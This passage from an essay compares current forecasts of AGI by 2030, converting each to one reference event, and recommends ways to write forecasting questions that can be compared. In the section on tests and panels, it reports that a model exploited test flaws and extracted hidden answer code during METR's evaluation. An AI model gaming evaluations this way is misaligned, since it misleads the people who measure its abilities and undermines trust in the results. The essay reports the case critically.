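The evidence behind the new dates is hard for outsiders to judge. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of help from AI, but said it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic removed the most important data before publication, saying it could help competitors. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest, and that the gap is growing. He used little or no data from Anthropic, which has released less of it, so his evidence and METR's mostly concern different companies. If he is right, the probabilities for 2027 are too high, whichever milestone they refer to.

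A reader who wants a probability for ASI in the strict sense can start from the team's figure for TED-AI and add two estimates of her own. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that nobody deliberately slows AI down before 2028, and that a slowdown would rule out ASI by then. If TED-AI does arrive before 2028, it will probably leave only a few months of the year for the next step, so she gives ASI a one in four chance of following in time. The result is

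80% × 35% × 25% = 7%

at the low end of the team's range, and 80% × 65% × 25% = 13% at the high end. She could therefore accept the team's forecast and the Defense One headline, and still think it very unlikely that superintelligence will arrive next year.

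## A worked comparison of current forecasts for 2030

Seven current forecasts seem to bear on how likely AGI is by the end of 2030, and their dates run from early 2027 to 2098. To compare them, we need a single reference event. We use the point at which one or more systems on sale can together do nearly all non-physical professional work at expert level and at a competitive cost, even if employers haven't bought them yet. This event would be useful to somebody deciding in late 2026 whether to spend four years training as an accountant.

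### The seven records

Both long-running questions on Metaculus belong in the comparison, as do the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel (LEAP) and the latest AI Impacts survey. The AI Futures team's newest forecast comes from Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The betting market is a Kalshi contract, whose rules and prices appear in Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*

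The last forecast has to come from the leader of an AI company. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) attributes a roughly 50% chance of AGI by 2030 to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. That forecast would be easy to convert, but the article doesn't report what he meant by AGI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic gives a date and a definition. Citing him, Anthropic told the White House in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, according to Redwood Research.

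| Forecast | Event | Resolution criteria | Stage | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | One system passes four tests | Written criteria | Exists and announced | None |
| Metaculus, first general AI | One system passes four harder tests, one of them physical | Written criteria | Exists and announced | None |
| LEAP experts | AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at up to five times the cost of labour | More than half of the panel agrees | On sale | Agreement before 2100 |
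| AI Impacts | Machines can do every task (HLMI) or every occupation (FAOL) better and more cheaply than people | None | Exists | No major disruption to science (HLMI only) |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks (TED-AI) | None | Exists | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Kalshi contract | OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI | OpenAI's own announcement | Announced | None |
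| Amodei | AI matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | None | Exists | None stated |

| Forecast | Number | When | Who |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Median 3 September 2027; quartiles 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029 | 26 October 2026 | About 1,800 users |
| Metaculus, first general AI | Median 8 November 2030; quartiles 26 March 2028 and October 2036 | 26 October 2026 | About 1,900 users |
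| LEAP experts | 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065, with the condition removed | April–May 2026 | AI experts on a standing panel |
| AI Impacts | 50% by 2042 (HLMI) or 2098 (FAOL) | December 2024 | 1,580 published researchers |
| Lifland and colleagues | 35–65% before 2028 | Published 10 November 2026 | Six authors |
| Kalshi contract | 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028, 44% before 2030 | Early April 2026 | Traders, number unknown |
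| Amodei | "Late 2026 or early 2027", no probability | March 2025 | One person, through his company |

### A direct comparison: the expert panel

Only the LEAP question describes nearly the same event as the reference. It is a little harder because it covers every occupation, and easier because AI can cost five times as much as a person. The panel could also take a while to agree that AGI had arrived. These differences are small enough to ignore here.

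The experts' unconditional 20% by 2039 limits their chance by the end of 2030 to at most 20%, and it is probably well below that. If the probability rises in a straight line from zero when the survey closed, 4.6 of the 13.6 years to the end of 2039 will have passed by the end of 2030, and the chance is

4.6 ÷ 13.6 × 20% = 7%.

The 20% limit follows from the experts' answers alone, while the 7% also depends on the straight line. The only published point for superforecasters is 40% by 2047, so their limit is 40%, which is much less useful.

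### Comparisons that need a bound or a bridge

**AI Impacts.** Coverage of the latest survey gives only the years in which each forecast reaches 50%, so the chance of either event by 2030 is below 50%. Assuming a constant yearly chance gives a closer estimate, and we can test that shape on the 2023 survey because more of its points are public. With a median 24 years away, this shape gives HLMI an 11% chance by 2027, and the researchers' combined forecast was 10%. With a median 93 years away, it gives FAOL 10% by 2037, which matches the published figure. For the latest survey, taken six years before the end of 2030, it gives

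- HLMI: 1 − 0.5^(6 ÷ 18) = 21%;
- FAOL: 1 − 0.5^(6 ÷ 74) = 5%.

Machines that can do every task can also do all professional work, so the reference event will have happened once they are on sale. If we assume a 75% chance that such machines are on sale by the end of 2030, given that they are possible by then, the researchers' answers to one question imply at least a 16% chance of the reference event, and their answers to the other imply at least 4%. These are minimums because software could do all professional work before robots can do physical work such as plumbing.

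The median forecast for Metaculus' harder question falls 53 days before the end of 2030. Interpolating between the median and the third quartile adds less than a percentage point for those days, which gives a chance of about 51% that the event happens by the end of the year. As with the panel's event, the reference event could come before or after this one, so the conversion needs both terms of the bridging formula.

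Suppose the reference event has a 20–60% chance of having happened by the end of 2030 if Metaculus' event has, and 10% if it hasn't. The converted forecast is then

- low: 51% × 20% + 49% × 10% = 15%;
- high: 51% × 60% + 49% × 10% = 36%.

**The AI Futures team.** Lifland and colleagues describe TED-AI as able to automate all white-collar work, so it covers the tasks in the reference event and meets a higher human standard, but it need not be on sale or affordable. The 35–65% range presumably reflects the spread of views within the team. It is for arrival before 2028, so each author's probability of arrival by the end of 2030 is at least as high.

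Two estimates connect the forecasts. One is the chance that nobody deliberately slows AI down before 2028, which the reader in the previous section put at 80%. The other is the chance that a TED-AI built before 2028 leads to an affordable product by the end of 2030. Three years is a long time for prices to fall, but a company might keep such a system to itself or a government might restrict it, so 70–90% seems reasonable. The results are

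- most cautious author: at least 35% × 80% × 70% = 20%;
- most confident author: at least 65% × 80% × 90% = 47%.

These are minimums because they leave out every future in which TED-AI arrives between 2028 and 2030, or arrives in spite of a slowdown.

### Forecasts from which nothing follows

Metaculus' users give weakly general AI more than a 75% chance by the end of 2030. Their first quartile, 23 September 2026, had already passed when the forecast stood on the site on 26 October, so about 27% of the probability lay on dates that were gone. Some users may think that an existing system qualifies and that a later ruling will say so, while others may not have updated. Removing the 27% would lower the guaranteed minimum for 2030 from 75% to

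(75 − 27) ÷ (100 − 27) = 66%.

Neither figure helps with the reference event. The easier event is so likely and so easy to achieve that the converted forecast is little more than the comparer's bridging estimate, and she would be reporting her own opinion as Metaculus' forecast. Metaculus' harder question is a better starting point.

The Kalshi contract doesn't help either, because the chance of an announcement implies little about AGI unless we know how far to trust the company. Prices for different deadlines implied a 15% chance of an announcement in the last nine months of 2026 but only an 11% chance in all of 2027. This suggests that traders had something other than steady technical progress in mind, though thin trading or the cost of tying up money could explain some of the difference.

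Amodei gave no probability with his forecast. Reading "expect" in the March 2025 document as more than 50% would put him near the most confident members of the AI Futures team, but that reading is a guess based on one word. He may also have changed his view since then, as FutureSearch lists him among the forecasters who moved their dates later during 2025.

| Group | Forecast | Its own event by the end of 2030 | Reference event by the end of 2030 |
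|---|---|---|---|
| Directly comparable | LEAP experts | At most 20% | At most 20%; about 7% on a straight line |
| Comparable through a bound or bridging estimate | AI Impacts, HLMI | About 21% | At least 16% |
| | AI Impacts, FAOL | About 5% | At least 4% |
| | Metaculus, first general AI | 51% | 15–36% |
| | Lifland and colleagues | At least 35–65%, without a slowdown | At least 20–47% |
| Not comparable | Metaculus, weakly general AI | More than 75% | Nothing follows |
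| | Kalshi contract | 44% by the end of 2029 | Nothing follows |
| | Amodei | No probability | Nothing follows without a guess |

### How far the spread shrinks

Before matching, the forecast probabilities for 2030 range from about 5% to more than 75%, a spread of at least 70 percentage points. After matching, they range from about 7% to at least 47%, a spread of roughly 40 points. Some of that reduction comes from excluding the highest figure because it described something else, so the reduction overstates how much the conversions reconciled the forecasts.

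Individual pairs are more informative. Metaculus' 51% is at least 31 points above the panel's limit of 20%, but the converted range of 15–36% overlaps with it. Those two groups may have the same view of the reference event. The most confident AI Futures author starts at least 45 points above the panel. Even the lower bridging estimate leaves

65% × 80% × 70% = 36%,

which is 16 points above anything the panel's experts could have meant. The higher estimate leaves 27 points.

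Different bridging estimates could close the gap. For the most confident author's forecast to match the panel's limit, the two estimates would have to multiply to 20 ÷ 65 = 31%, which could happen if a deliberate slowdown were more likely than not. For the most cautious author, the product would have to be 57%, close to the 56% used above. So the panel clearly disagrees with some of the AI Futures team, but not necessarily with all of them.

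### Is the rest a matter of definitions?

Wesney (2026), in *The Most Likely Timeline to AGI*, claims that most debates about timelines are about definitions rather than technology. He relies on the AI Impacts surveys, where changing the question from tasks to occupations moved the date by about seven decades. That experiment shows how much one population's answers depend on wording, but not that two people who give different dates must have different events in mind.

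Sarma and colleagues conclude the opposite in their RAND report. They find that substantial disagreement remains even among people who use the same definitions and information. The report synthesizes other people's work, and language models wrote most of the text under the researchers' direction, so this finding is a judgment about the literature rather than a measurement. A case in which several people forecast the same event from the same evidence would make the finding stronger.

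*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published by the AI Futures team in August 2026, compares three authors' forecasts of when the automated coder will arrive. This is the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI. The three forecasts use the same definition, model and publication date, and all are conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible.

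| Author | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo put the chance of the automated coder arriving by the end of 2030 at more than 90%, while Lifland's median was January 2030. The two are colleagues who publish together, but their 90% dates were 40 years apart, and differences in definition can't explain that gap.

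Part of the explanation is that people disagree about the present. One of the team's methods starts from "coding uplift", how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. If the uplift is u, the method assumes that u − 1 doubles at a steady rate until the uplift reaches the level of an automated coder. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and a final uplift of 20. The number of doublings needed is

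log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) = 4.2,

which takes 21 months and gives May 2028. Published measurements of the first input vary enormously. A METR study found uplifts from 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought these were too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. An internal survey at Anthropic gave an average of 4, and employees may well overestimate how much their company's product helps.

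| Uplift in August 2026 | Doublings needed | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 (METR's lowest figure) | 8.9 | Spring 2030 |
| 2 (Kokotajlo) | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| 4 (Anthropic staff) | 2.7 | Autumn 2027 |

With everything else unchanged, the choice of study moves the date by two and a half years. Slower doubling would move it further.

Amodei's forecast can also be compared with another for the same event and deadline. Anthropic said it expected powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research spelled out what Anthropic's definition of powerful AI would involve and put the chance of it arriving by then at about 6%. If "expected" meant more than 50%, the two forecasts were at least 44 points apart, but the two organizations didn't have the same information, because Anthropic can see its own unreleased models.

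Better benchmarks may not settle such disputes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted 2025 results about as well as people who expected it later. Epoch AI points out that someone who thinks benchmarks reveal little about real work can expect HLMI to arrive late without expecting slow progress on benchmarks. It sees this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away.

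### When people answered, and who they were

The AI Futures forecast is six months newer than the panel's, and developments in those months shortened its timelines. In August, Kokotajlo put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%. By November, all the authors thought it would probably arrive during 2027. The largest single reason was METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculate from it that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as in the past. Even under their most aggressive model, the chance of this had been less than 4%. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

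Perhaps the panel's experts would have changed their forecasts too. As a rough guide, the probability Metaculus users gave to the first general AI system arriving by the end of 2030 rose by about 15 percentage points between June and October. The same increase would take the panel from 7% to 22%, still well below 36%. The panel has also tended to change its views slowly. Its members rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average expected rating rose by only 0.20 among experts who answered both times, and by 0.39 among superforecasters.

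New evidence doesn't lead everyone to the same view. thezvi still puts the probability of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at under 50%, and thought that anyone surprised by the METR report should have updated months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal progress.

Expertise in AI can't explain much of the gap, because the panel's experts and superforecasters gave almost the same answers about AGI. A more likely factor is who chooses to forecast AI. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* makes this point about Samotsvety, a successful forecasting team that in 2023 put the chance of AGI by 2030 at about 28%. Superforecasters in a 2022 tournament had expected AGI much later.

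80,000 Hours notes that Samotsvety's members are selected for their interest in AI, while the tournament's superforecasters lacked expertise in it and had already been wrong about the growth of computing power. People who find short timelines plausible are more likely to specialise in AI, but people who study AI closely may also find good reasons to expect short timelines. Comparing the two groups can't separate these effects. The forecasts were also made at different times, which confounds the comparison further, since ChatGPT appeared between them and Samotsvety's predicted dates had moved earlier since 2022.

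Sarma and colleagues' position is the better supported of the two on the disagreement that remains after matching the events. Matching removes any proven disagreement between Metaculus' users and the panel, which supports the definitional view. But the panel still differs from the most confident AI Futures author, and timing probably explains only part of that gap. The AI Futures team's own August forecasts were also far apart, even though they needed no further matching.

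### How one question can mislead

Metaculus' two questions also show what can go wrong when a reader skips the matching. Saved copies of the page for the harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), record its forecasts from December 2024 onward, and Longterm Wiki preserves the value for February 2026. The last column gives values interpolated between the quartiles.

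| Read in | Weakly general AI, median | First general AI, median | Chance of first general AI by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 11 December 2026 | 1 January 2032 | 44% |
| February 2025 | No copy | 4 April 2030 | 52% |
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 | 37% |
| February 2026 | No copy | April 2033 | Unknown |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 | 36% |
| October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | 51% |

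Between October 2025 and June 2026, the median for weakly general AI moved eight months later, while the median for the first general AI system moved four months earlier. A journalist following only the question on weakly general AI could have reported that forecasters were losing confidence in AGI. Over the whole period in the table, the median for weakly general AI, the easier event, moved almost nine months later, and the median for the harder one moved almost 14 months earlier. The easier question's median was only two years away in December 2024, so the months that passed without a qualifying demonstration tended to push it back.

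On the harder question, users gave almost the same chance of AGI by the end of 2030 in October 2026 as in February 2025. They had become more doubtful during 2025 and then returned to roughly where they started. A reader who follows only this question could make a different mistake, taking the 27-month move to an earlier median between June and October 2026 as a dramatic new belief that AGI is near.

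## Writing questions whose answers can be compared

Most of the conversions in the comparison for 2030 were necessary because the question-setters had not planned for anyone to compare the answers. Question-setters can spare readers much of that work, but each improvement takes money or respondents' time, or reduces precision.

### Ask the same people again

The expert panel LEAP answered the same question about AI's impact by 2040 twice, nine months apart. Among the experts who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-level scale.

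Two surveys of different people could produce the same rise without anyone changing her mind. Suppose that some researchers always answer 7 and the rest always answer 9. If those who answer 9 make up 43% of the first sample and 53% of the second, the averages are

- first survey: 57% × 7 + 43% × 9 = 7.86;
- second survey: 47% × 7 + 53% × 9 = 8.06.

LEAP can rule this out because it compared each participant's forecast with their own earlier one. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that 15% of participants had raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% had lowered it by that much. Two surveys of different people would have shown only the small change in the average.

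The main drawback of surveying the same people repeatedly is that some drop out. LEAP had 339 experts in 2025, but only 264 people, including superforecasters, answered both rounds, so at least 75 experts missed one. If people who think AI matters less are more likely to leave, the panel will become less representative of the field over time. Panelists may also remember their earlier answers and hesitate to change them.

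Repeating a question also repeats any mistakes in it. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030. The questionnaire gave the current share as 2%, but a later version of the paper behind that figure implied about 4.1%. Someone who expected a ninefold increase would answer 18% after seeing the old figure and about 37% after seeing the new one. If LEAP repeats the question, it could show each figure to a random half of the panel. That would measure the effect of the correction, but only half as many people would answer the original version.

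### Ask one group about several thresholds

The same people should forecast an easier event and a harder one, then estimate the chance that the harder one has happened if the easier one has. Anyone comparing forecasts can then use that estimate to link the two events instead of having to invent one.

Asking for conditional probabilities also helps check whether each respondent's answers are consistent. Someone might give an 80% chance that AI can do most office jobs by 2035, a 20% chance that it can do every office job by then, and a 50% chance that it can do every office job by then if it can do most. Her first and last answers imply an 80% × 50% = 40% chance for every office job, twice her direct answer. An online questionnaire could show her the conflict and let her decide which answer to change.

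This takes time, and LEAP's early surveys already took the median expert 44 minutes. Thinking about a hard event can also affect the forecast for an easier one, as the list of occupations may have done in the AI Impacts surveys. Putting the questions in random order would show how large that effect is.

### Fix the human standard in time

The same wording can describe a different event each time it is used unless it fixes the year of the human standard, as LEAP's definition of AGI does with 2025. If AI tools raised a professional's output by 10% a year, she would produce 2.6 times as much in 2035 as in 2025, and without a fixed year AI would have to surpass that higher level.

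If a question compares AI in 2040 with professionals from 2025, somebody has to record how those professionals perform now. METR does this for software work. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt its tasks, and uses the times of those who succeed. These times are probably longer than those of someone who knows the project, because the contractors are new to each task.

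### Publish the whole answer

LEAP asks its panelists for a range of outcomes as well as a central forecast. Murphy and colleagues found that 49% of the variation in experts' forecasts came from each person's own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between people. A single median doesn't show either kind of variation. For example, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, but a quarter of the experts gave more than 81% and another quarter gave less than 30%.

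Publishing the exact wording and full results also lets outsiders check a summary. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment complains that the institute's blog post about another LEAP survey gave a very different account of the results than the full report did. Good Judgment recruits superforecasters and so has an interest in how people see them, but readers can check its complaint against the full report, which is public.

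A one-sentence headline can include a forecast's main assumptions, though it will be less catchy than "AGI by 2050". For the panel's AGI forecast, it could read: "In spring 2026, experts gave about a 40% chance that most of the panel would agree by 2050 that AGI exists, or 50% assuming that this happens before 2100." Publishing everyone's anonymous answers would also let readers combine them in other ways, though members of a small panel might be easy to identify.

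### Open a new version when a test goes out of date

METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a new version of the test that measures this, with 228 tasks instead of 170. METR kept the version 1.0 results available alongside the new ones, with a dated list of changes that includes a March 2026 correction of a statistical mistake.

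Keeping both is useful because a model's score can change when the model hasn't. In August 2025, METR used the old version to measure GPT-5's 50% time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives 3 hours for the same model. A question about when AI would reach two and a half hours would therefore need to name the version.

A question-setter can do the same by leaving the old question open, with its text unchanged, and asking the same forecasters about both versions for a year or two. If models' scores on the new test average 1.4 times their scores on the old one, a forecast of 5 hours on the old test corresponds to about 7 hours on the new one. This conversion works only where both tests are reliable. METR has warned since May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so it may never be possible to check a forecast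 of 24 hours on version 1.1 against a trustworthy result.

Running both versions is slow, since each evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks, but not doing so can leave results unclear. LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, changes its problems over time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of hard problems (five out of 15, according to a commenter). Todd gives 53% for the end of 2025, perhaps from a different set. Experts had forecast 14% for 2026, which was too low either way, but the size of their error depends on which set counts.

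### Choose between a test and a panel

A precise test works best for a narrow ability and a deadline a year or two away. Anyone can check the score, and forecasters can think about AI instead of guessing how a group of judges will rule. The short deadline also means they soon find out whether they were right.

A system can pass a test without having the ability the test was meant to detect. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the organisation's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. A question that used a record index score as proof of professional ability would have resolved too early.

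Benchmark tasks are also tidier than most jobs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026, agents completed 46% of research tasks at OpenAI that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Benchmark estimates are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Some of the difference arises because METR times people who are new to a task, but Naam puts that effect at up to a factor of ten, which still leaves a large gap.

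A model may also cheat. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in the tests and in one case extracted hidden code that showed the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it treated those attempts. Results obtained without cheating can still be too imprecise to settle a question. Lee notes that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. If the threshold were 8 hours, the central estimate would meet it but the lower end of the interval would not, so the question has to specify which one counts.

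A panel is most useful for judging whether a broad event decades away has happened. Its members can reject a result that meets the stated criteria but not their intent, and they can assess work that has no answer key. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models in METR's November 2026 update had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, which an automatic check could hardly have determined.

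But a panel's standards can drift as its members change or get used to better AI. To detect this, the organisers could keep examples of AI work from 2026 and have the panel grade them before every vote. If the panel gives them 6 out of 10 in 2026 and 3 out of 10 in 2036, it has become stricter.

Forecasters may also predict what the panel will decide instead of whether the event will happen, and LEAP's forecasts of vote shares showed how easily readers can confuse the two. Asking for both probabilities helps to separate them. If a forecaster gives a 50% chance that AGI will arrive by 2045 but only a 35% chance that a panel will agree it has, the 15-point difference shows how much of her doubt concerns the panel.

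### Score forecasters on questions that resolve soon

Forecasters who disagree about 2045 can be compared much sooner if they all answer some questions about next year. A common measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower scores are better. Suppose Leo gives a 60% chance that METR's 80% time horizon will exceed six hours by the end of 2026, and Mina gives a 20% chance.

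| | Leo's score | Mina's score |
|---|---|---|
| It does | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 | (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 |
| It doesn't | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |

LEAP's median forecasts of this horizon for the end of 2026 were 3 hours among the public, 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. METR's May result of 3 hours 6 minutes had already exceeded the public's median forecast.

All three medians are probably too low. The record has recently doubled about every four months, and at that pace it would have passed six hours in September. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a work week, but doesn't give the success rate. If the model's 50% horizon is a 40-hour work week, the superforecasters' median can be right only if its 80% horizon is less than a tenth as long.

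Todd dates the three-hour mark to April, while METR published the result on 8 May. He may be using the model's release date. Anyone writing a question about the month would need to specify which date counts.

His scoring from October 2026 covers several other forecasts:

| Subject | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd himself) | 94% by September 2026 |
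| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | $38 billion in September 2026 (the *AI 2027* scenario) | About $65 billion |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open mathematical problem | About 2054 (AI researchers, December 2024) | Proposed solution in September 2026 |
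| Large effects on GDP and employment | None yet (most forecasters) | None yet |

Todd estimates that what company leaders predicted for six months ahead tended to happen within six to 18 months. The leaders hadn't answered the same questions as the panel, so his comparison with them is looser than his comparison of experts with superforecasters.

The results of a survey of forecasts for 2025 were less one-sided. Epoch AI found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, the median forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest error was on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, where the median forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. Where forecasters missed, they were again too low, but their forecasts were still informative a year ahead.

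### Test whether short-run accuracy carries over

Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate on short-run questions in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the best available test of whether to rely on the most accurate short-run forecasters for the date of AGI. This finding comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which covers 169 participants and 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025.

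The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could be due to chance. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The superforecasters' median for advanced AI was 2060 and the experts' was 2046, but about three years of results gave no reason to prefer either date. In Epoch AI's survey, expecting HLMI early also made little difference to accuracy.

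Leo and Mina show when a short-run result should count. If the horizon exceeds six hours, Leo had thought this three times as likely as Mina had. A reader who trusted them equally beforehand should now put 75% of her trust in Leo. If Leo gives AGI a 50% chance by 2035 and Mina gives 10%, the reader's own estimate rises from 30% to

75% × 50% + 25% × 10% = 40%.

This assumes that both forecasts rest on the same beliefs. Mina may expect late AGI because she doubts that success on tidy tasks carries over to work that needs judgment. If so, a longer time horizon is no evidence against her view. The two would do better to forecast OpenAI's success rate on four-to-eight-hour research tasks, which rose from 13% to 35% between March and October 2026. These tasks are real work, though OpenAI produces the figures and could change its method.

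For company leaders, Todd's rule would multiply the time until the predicted date by as much as three. Dario Amodei's March 2025 forecast of "late 2026 or early 2027" would then extend as far as late 2030. But the rule is based on predictions made a few months ahead, and nothing shows that errors grow in proportion over longer periods.

The Forecasting Research Institute hopes to identify its most accurate panelists and see what else they believe. After 18 months of rapid progress, people who always expect rapid progress will rank near the top, whether or not they understand AI better. They will also predict early dates for AGI, so it will look as if skilled forecasters expect AGI soon. The institute could reduce this problem by also scoring questions on which cautious forecasters did well, such as AI's effects on GDP and employment.

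### A model question

The question below describes the reference event from the comparison for 2030. Resolving it would require 1,000 tasks (20 in each of 50 occupations) and a lot of paid grading, so only a well-funded organisation could do it.

| Wording | Reason |
|---|---|
| "Professional work by AI, version 1. We will not change this text." | Answers from different years will concern the same event. |
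| "What is the probability that, by the end of 2030, 2035, 2040, 2050 and 2100, AI on public sale will have become able to do at least 90% of the listed tasks in at least 45 of the 50 listed occupations?" | Five dates give a curve. "On public sale" fixes the stage, and allowing five failures stops one unusual occupation from deciding the result. |
| "The lists cover only non-physical work that people did for pay in 2025." | Progress in robotics won't affect the answer, and the occupations stay the same. |
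| "One system may do all the work, or several may share it. No person may help after giving the initial instructions." | Employers need the work done, however many systems it takes. Human help could hide what AI can't do. |
| "The work must be at least as good as stored examples by 90th-percentile professionals from 2025." | The standard can't rise, and graders can still consult it in 2050. |
| "The AI, including failed attempts, must cost no more than the professional's 2025 pay for the task, adjusted for inflation." | An AI that is cheap to run but usually fails can be expensive to use. |
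| "Each January, independent testers will run secret tasks. Three professionals will grade each result without knowing whether a person or an AI produced it." | Developers can't train on the tasks, and people can judge work that has no answer key. |
| "A result that depends on breaking a task's rules counts as a failure." | Otherwise the outcome could depend on how testers treat cheating. |
| "The event happens when the necessary AI is on sale at the necessary price, even if testers confirm it later." | A delay in testing won't change the date. |
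| "If testing ends, a panel of nine will decide by majority, after grading ten stored examples of AI work from 2026." | The question can outlive the testers, and the examples reveal any drift in the panel's standards. |
| "Allow for wars, laws, deliberate slowdowns and the chance that this never happens." | Readers won't have a condition to remove. |
| "A random half of respondents will instead give the years by which the probability reaches 10%, 50% and 90%, or answer 'never'." | The organisers can measure the framing effect. |
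| "Give the same probabilities for 25 occupations. If AI has reached 25 by the end of 2035, what is the chance that it has also reached 45?" | These answers supply a bridging estimate and a check for coherence. |
| "What is the probability that AI will succeed in at least ten occupations in the test of January 2028?" | Forecasters get a score soon, on the same kind of work as the main question. |
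| "We will ask the same people every year and publish all answers anonymously, with this text." | Readers can follow individual changes of mind and combine the answers as they like. |
| "If the test becomes outdated, we will open version 2 and run both for two years." | Forecasters' answers to both versions will show how the old results relate to the new ones. |
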